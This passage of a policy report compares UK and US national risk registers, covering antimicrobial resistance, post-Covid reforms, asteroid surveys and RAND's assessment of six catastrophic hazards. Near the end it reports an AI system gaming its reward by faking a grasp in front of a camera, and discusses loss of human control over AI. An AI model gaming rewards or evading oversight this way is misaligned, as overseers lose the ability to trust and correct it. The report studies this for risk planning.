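By February 2025, officials had classed AMR as a chronic risk, a category the government developed after Covid-19. The National Audit Office noted that AMR was one of only six of the 26 chronic risks directly linked to loss of life. The list of chronic risks was still unpublished, and the auditors suggested that publishing it might make more people aware of the problem. The government published the list in July 2025.

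According to the AMR entry in the UK government's analysis, antibiotic use in UK livestock has fallen by 59% since 2014, but worldwide use in livestock rose by an estimated 58% between 2010 and 2020. People around the world took 46% more antibiotics in 2018 than in 2000. In England, severe resistant infections increased by 6.6% between 2020 and 2022, to nearly 58,000.

The entry then sets out several possible futures. In one, the rest of the world reduces its use of antimicrobials and slows the evolution of resistance. In another, multi-resistant microbes become dominant in healthcare, making hip replacements and caesarean sections more dangerous. Officials also linked resistance to other risks, such as an outbreak of animal disease, which may lead farmers to use more antibiotics.

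The chronic analysis describes resistance better than the 2015 scenario did, because officials no longer had to turn decades of harm into one outbreak. But it makes risks harder to compare. A minister can see from the acute register that officials consider a pandemic worse than a river flood. The chronic analysis lists AMR alongside fraud, skills shortages and 23 other problems without ranking or scoring them, so it doesn't show which deserves money first.

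The chronic label also fits only part of the hazard. The auditors pointed out that resistance could, in some circumstances, cause an emergency that needed an immediate response. The government's Biological Security Strategy of 2023 had already classed AMR as a high-consequence risk and promised to include it in a "Biothreats Radar", a system for monitoring biological threats in real time.

### What recognition achieved

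The register seems to have prompted little of what the government did about resistance. The Department of Health published its first strategy in 2000. A new five-year strategy followed in September 2013, six months after Davies's report, but the department had been working on it before her report came out. Cameron announced the O'Neill Review eight months before the 2015 register appeared. By the time the register included paragraphs on AMR, the government already had a cross-government steering group to oversee the work.

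Davies's campaign probably had more effect than the register entry she asked for. Anna Dixon, an MP who had been a civil servant in the Department of Health at the time, credited her at the 2025 hearing with championing the issue in Britain and abroad. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, otherwise critical of the government's figures, also credited her for a United Nations meeting in September 2016 at which all 193 member states signed a declaration on resistance. Even the campaign's effect is hard to isolate, because scientists and the World Health Organization were also pressing for action.

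The government spent about £567 million directly on AMR programmes in the four years from 2020–21, of which £417 million went on health research and international aid. Its plan for 2019–2024 had five measurable targets for the UK, and the National Audit Office found that the government had met only one.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut drug-resistant infections in people by 10% between 2018 and 2025 | 13% above the 2018 level by 2023 |
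| Halve Gram-negative bloodstream infections linked to healthcare by 2023–24 | Only a slight fall |
| Cut antibiotic use in people by 15% by 2024 | Only slightly below the 2018 level in 2023 |
| Report how many prescriptions a diagnostic test supported | NHS England could not measure this reliably |
| Cut antibiotic use in food-producing animals by 25% between 2016 and 2020 | 22.6% by 2020, and target reached in 2021 |

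The plan also contained 128 commitments for the health and environment departments, without explicit deadlines. They had completed seven by January 2024.

Health officials partly blamed the pandemic for the missed targets. They also thought they had set the targets too high, because they had based them on the earlier success against MRSA, which turned out to be a poor comparison. Davies had attributed that success partly to hospital targets and compulsory reporting of cases, neither of which depended on the national register. The one target the government met was in farming, where the environment department had spent only about £16 million and relied mainly on persuading vets and other private groups to take voluntary measures.

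The programme missed its targets, but resistance might have grown faster without it. In 2019 about 11% of the most worrying infections in the UK were resistant, compared with 22% across the European Union and its closest neighbours. *Antimicrobial resistance* (Parkinson, Toole and Popescu, 2025), evidence submitted to MPs by the research institute RAND Europe, describes Britain as a world leader in research and in tracking resistant microbes through their genes. The government has nonetheless lowered its targets. Under the plan for 2024–2029, it aims to keep resistant infections at or below the 2019–20 level and to cut antibiotic use in people by 5%. Officials argue that even this will be hard with an ageing population.

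The most original measure is a fixed subscription that the NHS pays companies for certain important antibiotics, however many doses patients take. A company can then earn a return on an antibiotic even if doctors use it sparingly to keep it effective. The NHS has tested this with two drugs, and the first round of contracts will cost an estimated £1.9 billion over 16 years. But Britain is only 3% of the world market for antibiotics, so other countries would probably have to do the same before companies invested much more in new ones.

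Preparation for an acute emergency is less advanced. In February 2025 the National Audit Office knew of no national exercise that had ever included resistance, ten years after officials had described an outbreak with 80,000 deaths. Health officials told MPs that the country had some resilience to the chronic threat but that an acute one would be "more challenging", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *UK would struggle with emergency response to antimicrobial infection epidemic, MPs warn* (2025). In June the Public Accounts Committee warned that Britain would struggle to expand its response to an epidemic of resistant infections. *Government agrees AMR recommendations outlined by Public Accounts Committee* (2025), by BIVDA, a trade body for makers of diagnostic tests, reports that the government accepted all of the committee's recommendations in August. In September the government reported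 that six parts of its current plan were complete, 63 were on track, 13 were at risk, 18 had not started and two had been cancelled.

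## How Covid-19 changed the rules for listing, 2020–2026

After Covid-19, a wider overhaul of British risk assessment led to the separate analysis of chronic risks, where the government eventually put antimicrobial resistance. In the 2017 register, officials had estimated that an emerging infectious disease might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19. In January 2023, the peer who opened a House of Lords (2023) debate put the toll at about 211,000.

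Officials had been confident in their preparations. In 2019 Britain came second in an international index of health security. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, later described an "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be influenza.

A House of Lords committee, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the public inquiry into Covid-19 all looked for faults in the system. Critics' main complaints were that officials relied on one worst case for each hazard, looked only a short way ahead, kept too much secret and heard too little outside criticism.

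### The reviews and the government's replies

The House of Lords appointed its committee in October 2020. The committee heard 85 witnesses, and its members read a restricted version of the classified assessment. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), published on 3 December, concluded that the assessment was not rigorous enough to justify officials' confidence in it. The committee wanted a replacement that covered plans and vulnerabilities as well as risks, with a five-year horizon, annual updates, several scenarios for hazards that could take different forms, and a presumption that the government would publish the contents. Ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), but this general agreement committed them to very little.

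The Civil Contingencies Secretariat had meanwhile asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 assessment. The engineers consulted more than 130 people who worked on the assessment or used it, and made 13 recommendations. The Academy published the lessons in April 2023 in *Building resilience*, which records that officials had already adopted many of the recommendations in the 2021–22 round. The University of Sheffield (2023) adds that the findings influenced the government's resilience framework of late 2022. Both organisations have a stake in the review, which the Academy carried out and a Sheffield professor, Joan Cordiner, led. But several later reforms closely match the engineers' recommendations.

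The public inquiry published its first report in July 2024, concluding that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It made ten recommendations, including a better approach to risk assessment, stronger leadership from the Cabinet Office, an independent statutory body, and regular use of "red teams" to look for weaknesses in plans. The government replied in January 2025 and reported on its progress that July (UK Government, 2025).

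Ministers kept the system of lead departments, but the Cabinet Office now shares the lead on risks that would affect the whole country, such as a pandemic or a national power failure. It has also written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for when it would take over the response. Risks at the top of the register therefore get more central planning than they did before Covid-19.

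### One worst case for each hazard

Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Lords committee that the government had given pandemic influenza "monomaniacal attention". Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, and two of his predecessors suggested using several scenarios for each hazard.

The Academy's engineers had a further objection, which was that a single scenario can hide the total risk. Suppose a hazard can take five forms, each with a 1% chance of occurring within five years. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is:

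1 − (1 − 0.01)^5 ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

An official who scores only one of the five forms will report 1%.

This charge was the most relevant of the four to Covid-19. In 2017 officials gave emerging infectious diseases the same likelihood score as pandemic influenza, 4 out of 5, but described only a small outbreak. A second, much larger scenario would have shown planners that a disease other than influenza could cause a pandemic.

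Officials quickly corrected the category, replacing "pandemic influenza" with "pandemics" in the December 2020 register. According to the Cabinet Office, planners had based the earlier worst case on influenza but now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread.

Officials have been slower to change the general method. The government promised that in late 2025 it would begin reviewing how to give additional scenarios more prominence. In July 2026 officials still described one reasonable worst case for each risk. The register does contain linked versions of some hazards, such as tidal, river and surface water flooding, but the pandemic entry has none.

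More scenarios would also make the classified assessment longer. The Lords committee thought it was already too long to be useful, and local planners have little time to keep up with it. A few contrasting scenarios for the most uncertain hazards would probably help more than several for every risk.

The Academy's most radical proposal was to replace likelihood with preparedness on the matrix. For each risk, officials would estimate the harm from a range of scenarios and assess how well the country could prevent, respond to and recover from them. They would plot impact against preparedness, so a severe hazard nobody had planned for would stand out.

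This would suit a hazard that has never happened, because officials can often judge the state of their plans better than they can judge the probability of the event. But two hazards can be equally severe and equally neglected even if one is a thousand times more likely than the other, and a minister with a limited budget needs to know that. The engineers accepted that likelihood would still matter, particularly where the government could not expand its response quickly. By July 2025 the Cabinet Office had started work with the Academy on a pilot, but the 2026 matrix still plots impact against likelihood.

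The Lords also heard that averaging the different kinds of impact produced a meaningless number, because mild effects in some areas could mask a very severe effect in another. In its 2026 guide, the UK government says that the most severe consequences drive the overall impact score, which partly answers this objection.

### How far ahead to look

The 2017 register had a five-year horizon. For the 2019 assessment, officials considered risks that might occur within two years and, according to the Academy, scored the chance that each would happen within one year. Hargreaves defended the short horizon, arguing that uncertainty grows as officials look further ahead. Vallance disagreed, telling the peers that "if you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

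Officials have since returned to a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards. The boundaries between the likelihood scores are the same as in December 2020, so the longer period raises the scores of many rare events even if the hazards themselves have not changed. The table shows this for three hazards with a constant yearly probability, and includes the 15-year period that the Lords wanted officials to consider as well.

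| Average frequency | Within one year | Within five years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.1% (score 1) | 0.5% (score 2) | 1.5% (score 3) |
| Once in 200 years | 0.5% (score 2) | 2.5% (score 3) | 7.2% (score 4) |
| Once in 50 years | 2% (score 3) | 9.6% (score 4) | 26% (score 5) |

Malicious threats still have a two-year horizon, so they are awkward to compare with other risks. An attack with a 2% chance each year has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3, while a natural hazard with the same yearly chance scores 4. Vallance had warned that differences in how officials calculate the two kinds of likelihood could skew planning and funding.

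The Lords committee wanted the 15-year assessment to cover chronic risks, unlikely events, events that are hard to date and the most serious risks. Officials now assess chronic risks over longer periods, but they still assess acute risks over two to five years. An acute risk that is very unlikely before 2031 but plausible by 2041 can therefore still get a low score.

The committee also heard about "velocity", the speed at which a risk can go from unlikely to likely. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, called it a blind spot in the assessment, and the committee recommended reviewing fast-changing risks more often. A longer horizon helps only if officials consider how the hazard will change over that period. If they assume next year's probability will apply for the next five years, they may still underestimate a technology that is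 improving quickly.

Officials began reviewing risks on a rolling basis, and the January 2025 register was the first produced this way. It came out 17 months after the previous edition, and the 2026 edition followed 18 months later. The gap between the 2017 and 2020 registers had been more than three years. The new pace is a clear improvement but falls short of the annual reassessment the committee wanted. Gideon Henderson, a departmental chief scientist, had told the peers that continuous review was not enough without deadlines to force officials to act.

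### Secrecy and outside challenge

The Lords committee thought the government kept information secret too readily, sometimes because officials feared criticism. Local emergency planners, charities and businesses struggled to find out what to prepare for.

The estimate of 100 deaths was in the public register, so secrecy does not explain it. Secrecy about exercises did more harm. In 2016 officials simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and a large outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS in Exercise Alice. After Cygnus, they concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Alice showed the need for clearer choices between quarantine and self-isolation and better instructions for protective equipment. The public version of the Cygnus report dates from November 2020 and that of the Alice report from October 2021, so few outsiders could ask why the government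 had not acted on the findings. The government has since promised to publish the findings of its largest exercises, normally within a year, unless it has a good reason not to.

The register has become more open. Officials presented the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) as more transparent than any earlier edition, and for the 2026 edition they adopted a policy of being "transparent by default". The number of risks in the public register rose from 38 in 2020, when the classified assessment had more than 130, to 89 in the 2023 edition. Part of this increase comes from publishing more of what officials already assessed and from splitting broad categories, so it doesn't mean the number of dangers more than doubled.

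The longer list gives little guidance on where to spend money, a disadvantage the Lords committee foresaw. Peter Ricketts, a former national security adviser, had told the committee that this was true even of a list of 38 risks. The committee wanted planning to focus on consequences that many emergencies share, with a shorter list of hazards that need special plans. The government does plan for shared consequences, but it has also lengthened the list.

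Before Covid-19, the biosecurity expert Piers Millett found that senior policymakers reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions. Outside experts now review the assessment in a more organised way. By July 2025 the government had set up five advisory groups of technical and scientific experts and expected three more by early 2026. It had also planned a red-team pilot for autumn 2025.

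More experts might not have prevented the mistake. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens had endorsed an earlier version of the new-disease scenario, and its members were well qualified to judge the figures for an outbreak that hospitals contained. But a red team could have asked what would happen if hospitals did not contain it. The reforms will therefore work best if reviewers can challenge the choice of scenario as well as the numbers.

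### Separating acute and chronic risks

The Lords committee and the Academy agreed that the old assessment dealt badly with slow-moving risks. The committee wanted to keep these risks in the main assessment and add the 15-year view, but the Academy recommended a separate but linked process, which the government chose.

The engineers had good practical reasons. Officials struggled to fit chronic risks into worst-case scenarios, and local planners found them confusing. In the December 2020 register, for example, officials put antimicrobial resistance on the matrix, five years after leaving it off, and gave it the middle impact score, the same as severe space weather. The example figures for that score included 41 to 200 deaths, but resistance was already killing thousands of people a year. The figures were only a guide, but it is hard to see what a planner could have learned from comparing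 the two risks.

The government published its first *Chronic risks analysis* in July 2025. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, produced it. They chose the risks after consulting people inside and outside government, and grouped them into seven themes.

| Theme | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 | Fraud and illicit finance |
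| Technology and cyber security | 5 | Reliance on digital platforms |
| Geopolitical | 2 | Challenges to international institutions |
| Environmental | 4 | Biodiversity loss |
| Societal | 3 | Disinformation |
| Biosecurity | 6 | Plant pests |
| Economic | 3 | Reliance on global supply chains |

Officials analysed only 25 of the 26 risks on the list. They held back the assessment of end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, because its implications were still under review.

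The analysis is more like a planning aid than a register. The UK government suggests that organisations choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, write short scenarios that combine them, and trace the effects from one year ahead to 20 years or more. This encourages people to consider combinations that the acute assessment might miss. But the countermeasures listed are only examples and may not be current policy. The analysis also describes the risks at one moment, and the government has promised only to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament.

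The main objection to the split between acute and chronic risks is that a chronic listing, unlike an acute one, does not by itself require an emergency plan. If a chronic risk can also produce a sudden crisis, officials may believe they have dealt with it when they have covered only the gradual part. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy comments on government response to Covid Inquiry module* welcomed the split but called the interaction between the two assessments "crucial".

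As a safeguard, the government requires departments to show how chronic risks affect the acute risks they are responsible for. This works well for climate change, because the register already has entries for floods, heatwaves and wildfires, and officials can adjust their scores. It works less well for a chronic risk that could cause a new kind of emergency, because there may be no acute entry to adjust. Asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include AI loss of control, the minister, Jarvis, replied that the government already listed AI as a chronic risk (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

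The definitions distinguish slow harm from sudden harm, and one subject can cause both, so it can appear in both assessments. Cyber threats, animal diseases and hostile states already do. Disinformation is a chronic risk, and in 2026 officials included the deterioration of online information in a new acute entry on interference in democracy. But someone still has to propose the sudden version of a risk and write a scenario for it.

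### What officials added and removed in July 2026

In the first edition after most of these reforms, the government added seven risks and removed one, disruption to Russian gas supplies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. These changes account for the increase from 89 risks to 95.

Official accounts differ on which seven risks were added. The press notice includes a cyber attack on police systems. The government's guide to the edition lists seven new risks, but not that one, and includes disruption to the criminal justice system. The table therefore lists eight.

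| New entry | Reason officials gave | Time from trigger to listing |
|---|---|---|
| Digital resilience failure | Worldwide IT outage of July 2024 | Two years |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Reported attacks on the water sector | Officials gave no dates |
| Interference in the democratic process | Threats to democracy | No single trigger |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Reliance on vulnerable technology | No single trigger |
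| Other disruption to data infrastructure | Reliance on vulnerable technology | No single trigger |
| Cyber attack on police systems | More sophisticated and widespread AI | No single trigger |
| Disruption to the criminal justice system | Pressure on essential services | No single trigger |
| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | Pressure on essential services | No single trigger |

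The clearest focusing event was the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved. Organisations in many industries depended on the same supplier, so one mistake disrupted them all at once.

Officials' scenario for digital resilience failure is much broader. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, such a failure could shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems, and cause widespread smartphone failures. The entry scores 4 for both likelihood and impact, the same as severe space weather, but its likelihood could be anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic.

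In 2020 officials gave "system failures" the lowest of the five impact scores. The categories are not identical, but the difference suggests that officials now expect a digital fault to spread much further. The CrowdStrike outage was evidence that one fault could affect many sectors, and officials extrapolated from it to a worse case that has not happened, which they had not done with SARS.

The new process was not noticeably faster at adding a new hazard to the public register. Digital resilience failure first appeared in July 2026, 24 months after the outage, having been absent from the January 2025 register. Volcanic ash had appeared 21 months after the eruption of April 2010. Officials may have assessed the digital risk earlier in the classified version, where rolling updates would make the most difference.

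Officials can update an existing entry without this delay. The 2026 register includes lessons from the 2025 power failure in Spain and Portugal. Officials also raised the impact rating of a water supply failure to catastrophic after further analysis, without a disaster to prompt them.

Officials had listed interference in the democratic process earlier than the announcement suggests. The 2020 register included "undermining the democratic process", again with the lowest impact score. The 2026 version covers attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates and voters, leaks of stolen information and foreign involvement in any of these. The government announced the new entry a week after proposing tougher checks on company donations and a cap on donations from overseas. The entry therefore supported a policy ministers were already pursuing, much as the antimicrobial resistance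 text had in 2015.

Officials named no single trigger for most of the new entries, so a hazard does not need a dramatic event to be listed. But all the new entries concern familiar systems, such as courts, pipelines and data centres, whose failure officials can describe in some detail.

The government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies from the register because Britain had become less reliant on them. It did not claim that Russia was less likely to cut them off. Severe space weather had been added because dependence on vulnerable technology was growing. Officials kept a separate entry for gas supply, so planners still have to prepare for a shortage whatever its cause.

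## Catastrophic hazards listed by law in the United States, 1994–2025

The US Congress has sometimes named a hazard itself and ordered officials to study it. It did this for asteroids, which had caused no major disaster in modern times, and in 2022 for a group of global catastrophes. This is more direct than the British process, in which a department must propose a hazard and show that it meets a threshold before officials add it to the national assessment.

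### The search for asteroids

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND, dates the first serious discussion of defending Earth against asteroids and comets to the early 1990s. In 1992 a NASA group led by the astronomer David Morrison proposed a systematic search called the Spaceguard Survey.

In July 1994, more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and some left dark marks larger than Earth. That same week, a House of Representatives committee voted to have NASA catalogue, within ten years, the asteroids and comets more than a kilometre across whose orbits cross Earth's. The collisions were an unusual focusing event because they harmed nobody, but they made it much easier to win support for a proposal that scientists had already written.

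In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids of that size, and in 2011 it announced that astronomers had done so. In 2005 Congress passed a law that extended the search to objects at least 140 metres across and gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of them. By the deadline astronomers had found fewer than half, a shortfall that anyone could measure because the law set a percentage and a date.

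The first modern impact to injure many people came after these mandates. In February 2013 a previously undetected object about 20 metres across exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast wave broke windows throughout the city and injured more than 1,000 people. The object was far too small for the survey Congress had ordered, so even completing that survey would not have provided a warning.

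### Estimating how often asteroids hit

Researchers can estimate the frequency of large impacts on Earth without waiting for one, by counting craters on the Moon. The Moon has no wind or rain, so its craters last for billions of years. Rocks that astronauts brought back show how old some of its surfaces are. Researchers divide the number of craters of a given size by the area and age of the surface to get an impact rate, then adjust it for Earth's larger size and stronger gravity.

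Sky surveys provide a separate estimate. Astronomers first work out how many asteroids exist, including those they have not found. If a telescope picks up 100 asteroids of a certain size and 44 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue probably contains about 44% of the total. This is roughly the position for near-Earth asteroids of 140 metres or more, of which astronomers know about 11,000:

11,000 / 0.44 = 25,000 asteroids

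From the shapes of their orbits, astronomers estimate that an average near-Earth asteroid has about two chances in a billion of hitting Earth each year:

25,000 × 0.000000002 = 0.00005

That is about one impact every 20,000 years. The full calculation also has to account for bright asteroids being easier to find than dark ones. The crater record gives an average over a very long time, while the surveys cover the asteroids that exist now, so the two methods are a useful check on each other.

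Willis and colleagues give rounded intervals for three other sizes. They think an object about 30 metres across could devastate a city, and one hits Earth about once a century. A 300-metre object could devastate a country and hits about once every 100,000 years. A three-kilometre object would have global effects and hits about once every 10 million years.

A country's size affects whether such a hazard would qualify for its register. The UK covers about 0.048% of Earth's surface, so the yearly chance that a 30-metre object hits it is:

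0.01 × 0.00048 ≈ 0.000005, or about 1 in 210,000

This is below the British threshold of 1 in 100,000, and British officials rejected asteroid strikes on populated areas. The United States is about 40 times as large, so the same calculation gives about 1 in 5,200. Asteroids in the 300-metre class reach the British threshold only if one counts impacts anywhere in the world.

Unusually, assessing the hazard from asteroids and comets also reduces the estimated risk. When astronomers find an asteroid and calculate that its orbit is safe for the next century, they can subtract it from the total, leaving only undiscovered asteroids as a concern. Comets are harder to rule out because many spend most of their time far from the Sun, so astronomers may discover them only months or a few years before an impact.

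### A 3% chance of impact

In December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid probably about 60 metres across that had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Willis and colleagues describe a planning scenario in which an asteroid 60–80 metres across releases as much energy as an 11-megaton nuclear explosion near a medium-sized American city, probably killing tens of thousands of people.

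The estimated chance of impact passed 1%, the agreed level for a public alert, in late January 2025. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued a notification on 29 January. It is one of two international groups set up in 2014 with United Nations backing. The other, which advises on space missions, began to discuss what could be done. NASA's estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% within a week.

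This rise and fall is normal. After a few weeks of observations, many slightly different orbits still fit the data. These orbits put the asteroid somewhere along a narrow strip of space on the date of the possible impact. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is roughly the share of the strip that Earth covers. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance is about 1% if the strip is 1.2 million kilometres long. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to about 3%. It drops to almost zero if the strip then shortens a little more and Earth falls outside it.

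The response was quick because astronomers had agreed in advance who would calculate the odds and how high they had to be before governments were told. NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had also practised the emergency response in four discussion exercises between 2013 and 2022, with warning times from weeks to years. A few hours' warning would call for something like a tornado response, and a few days' warning for something like a hurricane evacuation, so planners could reuse much of their existing preparations.

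In 2016 NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office to oversee the work. In 2022 the agency changed a small asteroid's orbit by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it, the only deflection method it has tested so far.

### The Strategic National Risk Assessment

The Strategic National Risk Assessment, the closest American equivalent to Britain's classified assessment, began with a presidential directive in March 2011. The Department of Homeland Security led the work, which was meant to help set national goals for emergency preparedness. It covered 23 kinds of event, including earthquakes, floods, pandemics, space weather, dam failures, cyber attacks and nuclear terrorism. It did not cover asteroid impacts, although Congress had ordered the 140-metre survey six years earlier.

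Officials chose events that had a distinct beginning and end, a clear connection to homeland security, and consequences above a minimum level, measured in money for some events and in casualties for others. They left out chronic social problems and long-term trends. For each event, they tried to give low, best and high estimates of how often it would happen and how much harm it would do. This was practical for hazards with long records, such as floods and earthquakes. Where the data were too poor for numbers, they described the risk in words.

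A draft of the *2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) labels its chapter on antibiotic-resistant bacteria "Qualitative" and gives the hazard no score. Yet the chapter reports that resistant infections affected two million Americans a year and cost $20–35 billion in extra healthcare, plus about $35 billion in lost productivity. It also uses the estimate of 23,000 deaths a year that British officials had scaled down for the UK. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the missing score.

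The drafters gave no reason, but the 2011 rules suggest that it was resistance's lack of a distinct beginning or end. British officials left resistance off their matrix the same year for a similar reason, but they did publish a scenario. The American drafters wrote that resistance might "evolve into a health security crisis", and they could have scored such a crisis as a separate event.

The missing score probably did little harm, because the White House had published a national strategy on resistant bacteria in September 2014 and the health department already led the government's response.

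### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

On 23 June 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill on disasters that could damage civilisation worldwide. They were the two most senior members of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which approved the bill by voice vote in August. The committee's report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), argues that the government should be better prepared for such events, even though they are unlikely and hard to foresee. Its argument mentions no recent disaster, although pandemics are one of its examples and Covid-19 was still killing Americans.

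The senators attached the proposal on improbable disasters to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, which helped the proposal get through Congress in six months. The text appears as an amendment in the Congressional Record (2022) for 11 October, and it became law on 23 December.

The Act, as reproduced in the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It lists severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The Act does not name AI. The Senate committee had mentioned AI in its report as a technology that people might abuse, and the researchers who later carried out the assessment chose to include it.

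The law requires two kinds of work. The first is a report to Congress, due within a year and then every ten years. The report must contain expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, an analysis of the most worrying threats, a list of possible threats "including even those that may have very low likelihood", and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade.

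The second is a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe, which officials must add to the federal government's emergency plans. They must assume that power, transport, communications, healthcare and water systems are all damaged, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help. Because the strategy deals with the consequences of a catastrophe, it would apply whatever the cause. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise.

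The final law was weaker than the bill the committee approved. Under that bill, the president would have had 90 days to set up a committee of senior officials from across the government, with a representative of the president as one of its two chairs. The enacted text includes no such committee, although the trade news site ExecutiveGov described one as part of the defence bill. The law gives the job to the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA, who must coordinate with more than a dozen other departments and agencies. Another clause in the U.S. Code rules out any new powers for the secretary beyond coordinating the assessments and reports.

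### How RAND assessed six catastrophes

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research on the six hazards and asked the same questions about each, including its causes, the harm it could do, the quality of the evidence and what might reduce the risk. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and losses of human capability, such as people's health or control over their own lives.

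RAND decided not to make probabilities the main result because the evidence for several hazards was too thin, and because it thought comparing such different processes by probability would hide more than it revealed. This is reasonable for individual threats, since the law asks for separate likelihoods only "where reasonably feasible and credible". But the law makes no such exception for the estimate of total risk over 30 years, and that estimate was not among the tasks RAND took on.

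| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Three-kilometre object about every 10 million years | Geological record and sky surveys | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear but incomplete geological record | Constant |
| Climate change | Below 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
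| Severe pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for engineered ones | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Rising |
| Artificial intelligence | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, by an unknown amount |

The two natural hazards are the only ones for which researchers can count past events over long periods. On these figures, a supervolcanic eruption is more than 600 times as frequent as the impact of a three-kilometre asteroid. Yet NASA has an office for asteroids, the law sets a target for surveying them, and a method of deflecting them has been tested. Willis and colleagues found no organised international effort to monitor supervolcanoes and no credible way to stop an eruption. Governments have prepared more for asteroids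 partly because people can act to prevent an impact, and partly because Congress gave NASA a specific task.

### RAND on artificial intelligence

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. Unlike an asteroid or a volcano, AI has no physical effect of its own, so the harm has to come through people or the systems they rely on. Someone could use AI to help plan an attack, or AI systems could influence important decisions in ways nobody intended.

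One cause of the second problem is a goal that does not quite match what people want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with a human observer rewarding success. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the ball. A similar mismatch in a system that runs part of an economy could do real damage before anyone noticed.

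Most of the AI chapter applies this reasoning to familiar disasters. For example, a military commander might order a retaliatory nuclear strike because of a false missile warning from a faulty AI system. AI might help someone design a pathogen, though they would still need a laboratory and the skill to make it. Attackers might also corrupt the data that AI systems use to manage a power grid. The researchers did not think there was enough evidence that these added dangers would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

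They considered loss of control separately, under the heading of human disempowerment. They said its likelihood over a century was unknowable and found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. They also objected that nobody had explained what a highly capable AI would do to cause a global catastrophe. This is a fair criticism, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found a shortage of such detailed accounts two years later.

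The conclusion about the next 30 years is less well supported. Willis and colleagues cite two articles for it, one about whether AI could be conscious and one about whether language models gain new abilities suddenly. Neither directly concerns whether people could lose control of AI. The researchers also warn elsewhere that low confidence does not mean low probability.

They quote expert opinion that points the other way. In one study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. Many had studied existential risk and may already have been more worried than other experts. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was also 5%. Such surveys are a poor basis for a precise score, but Congress had asked for expert estimates.

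The researchers listed ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, including human oversight of important decisions, monitoring after release and the ability to withdraw a faulty system. They wrote that planning for response and recovery was "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. This goes too far, because they themselves described how an attack on AI systems could cause widespread power cuts, and emergency planners can prepare for a power cut without knowing exactly what will cause it. The strategy that Congress ordered is based on the same idea.

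### What happened after the assessment

The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, and RAND's assessment came out at the end of October 2024. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, calls it the Department of Homeland Security's own assessment, but RAND published it with a notice that the results did not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. Officials can therefore use the findings without having to adopt them.

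Outside groups continued to push for the Act to be carried out. In September 2024, the advocacy organisation Global Shield held a meeting on how to do this with members of Congress and representatives of FEMA and RAND, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund Global Shield with a $550,000 grant. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* treats the law as a blueprint for assessing catastrophic risks, but says that no government has yet made a systematic effort to understand them.

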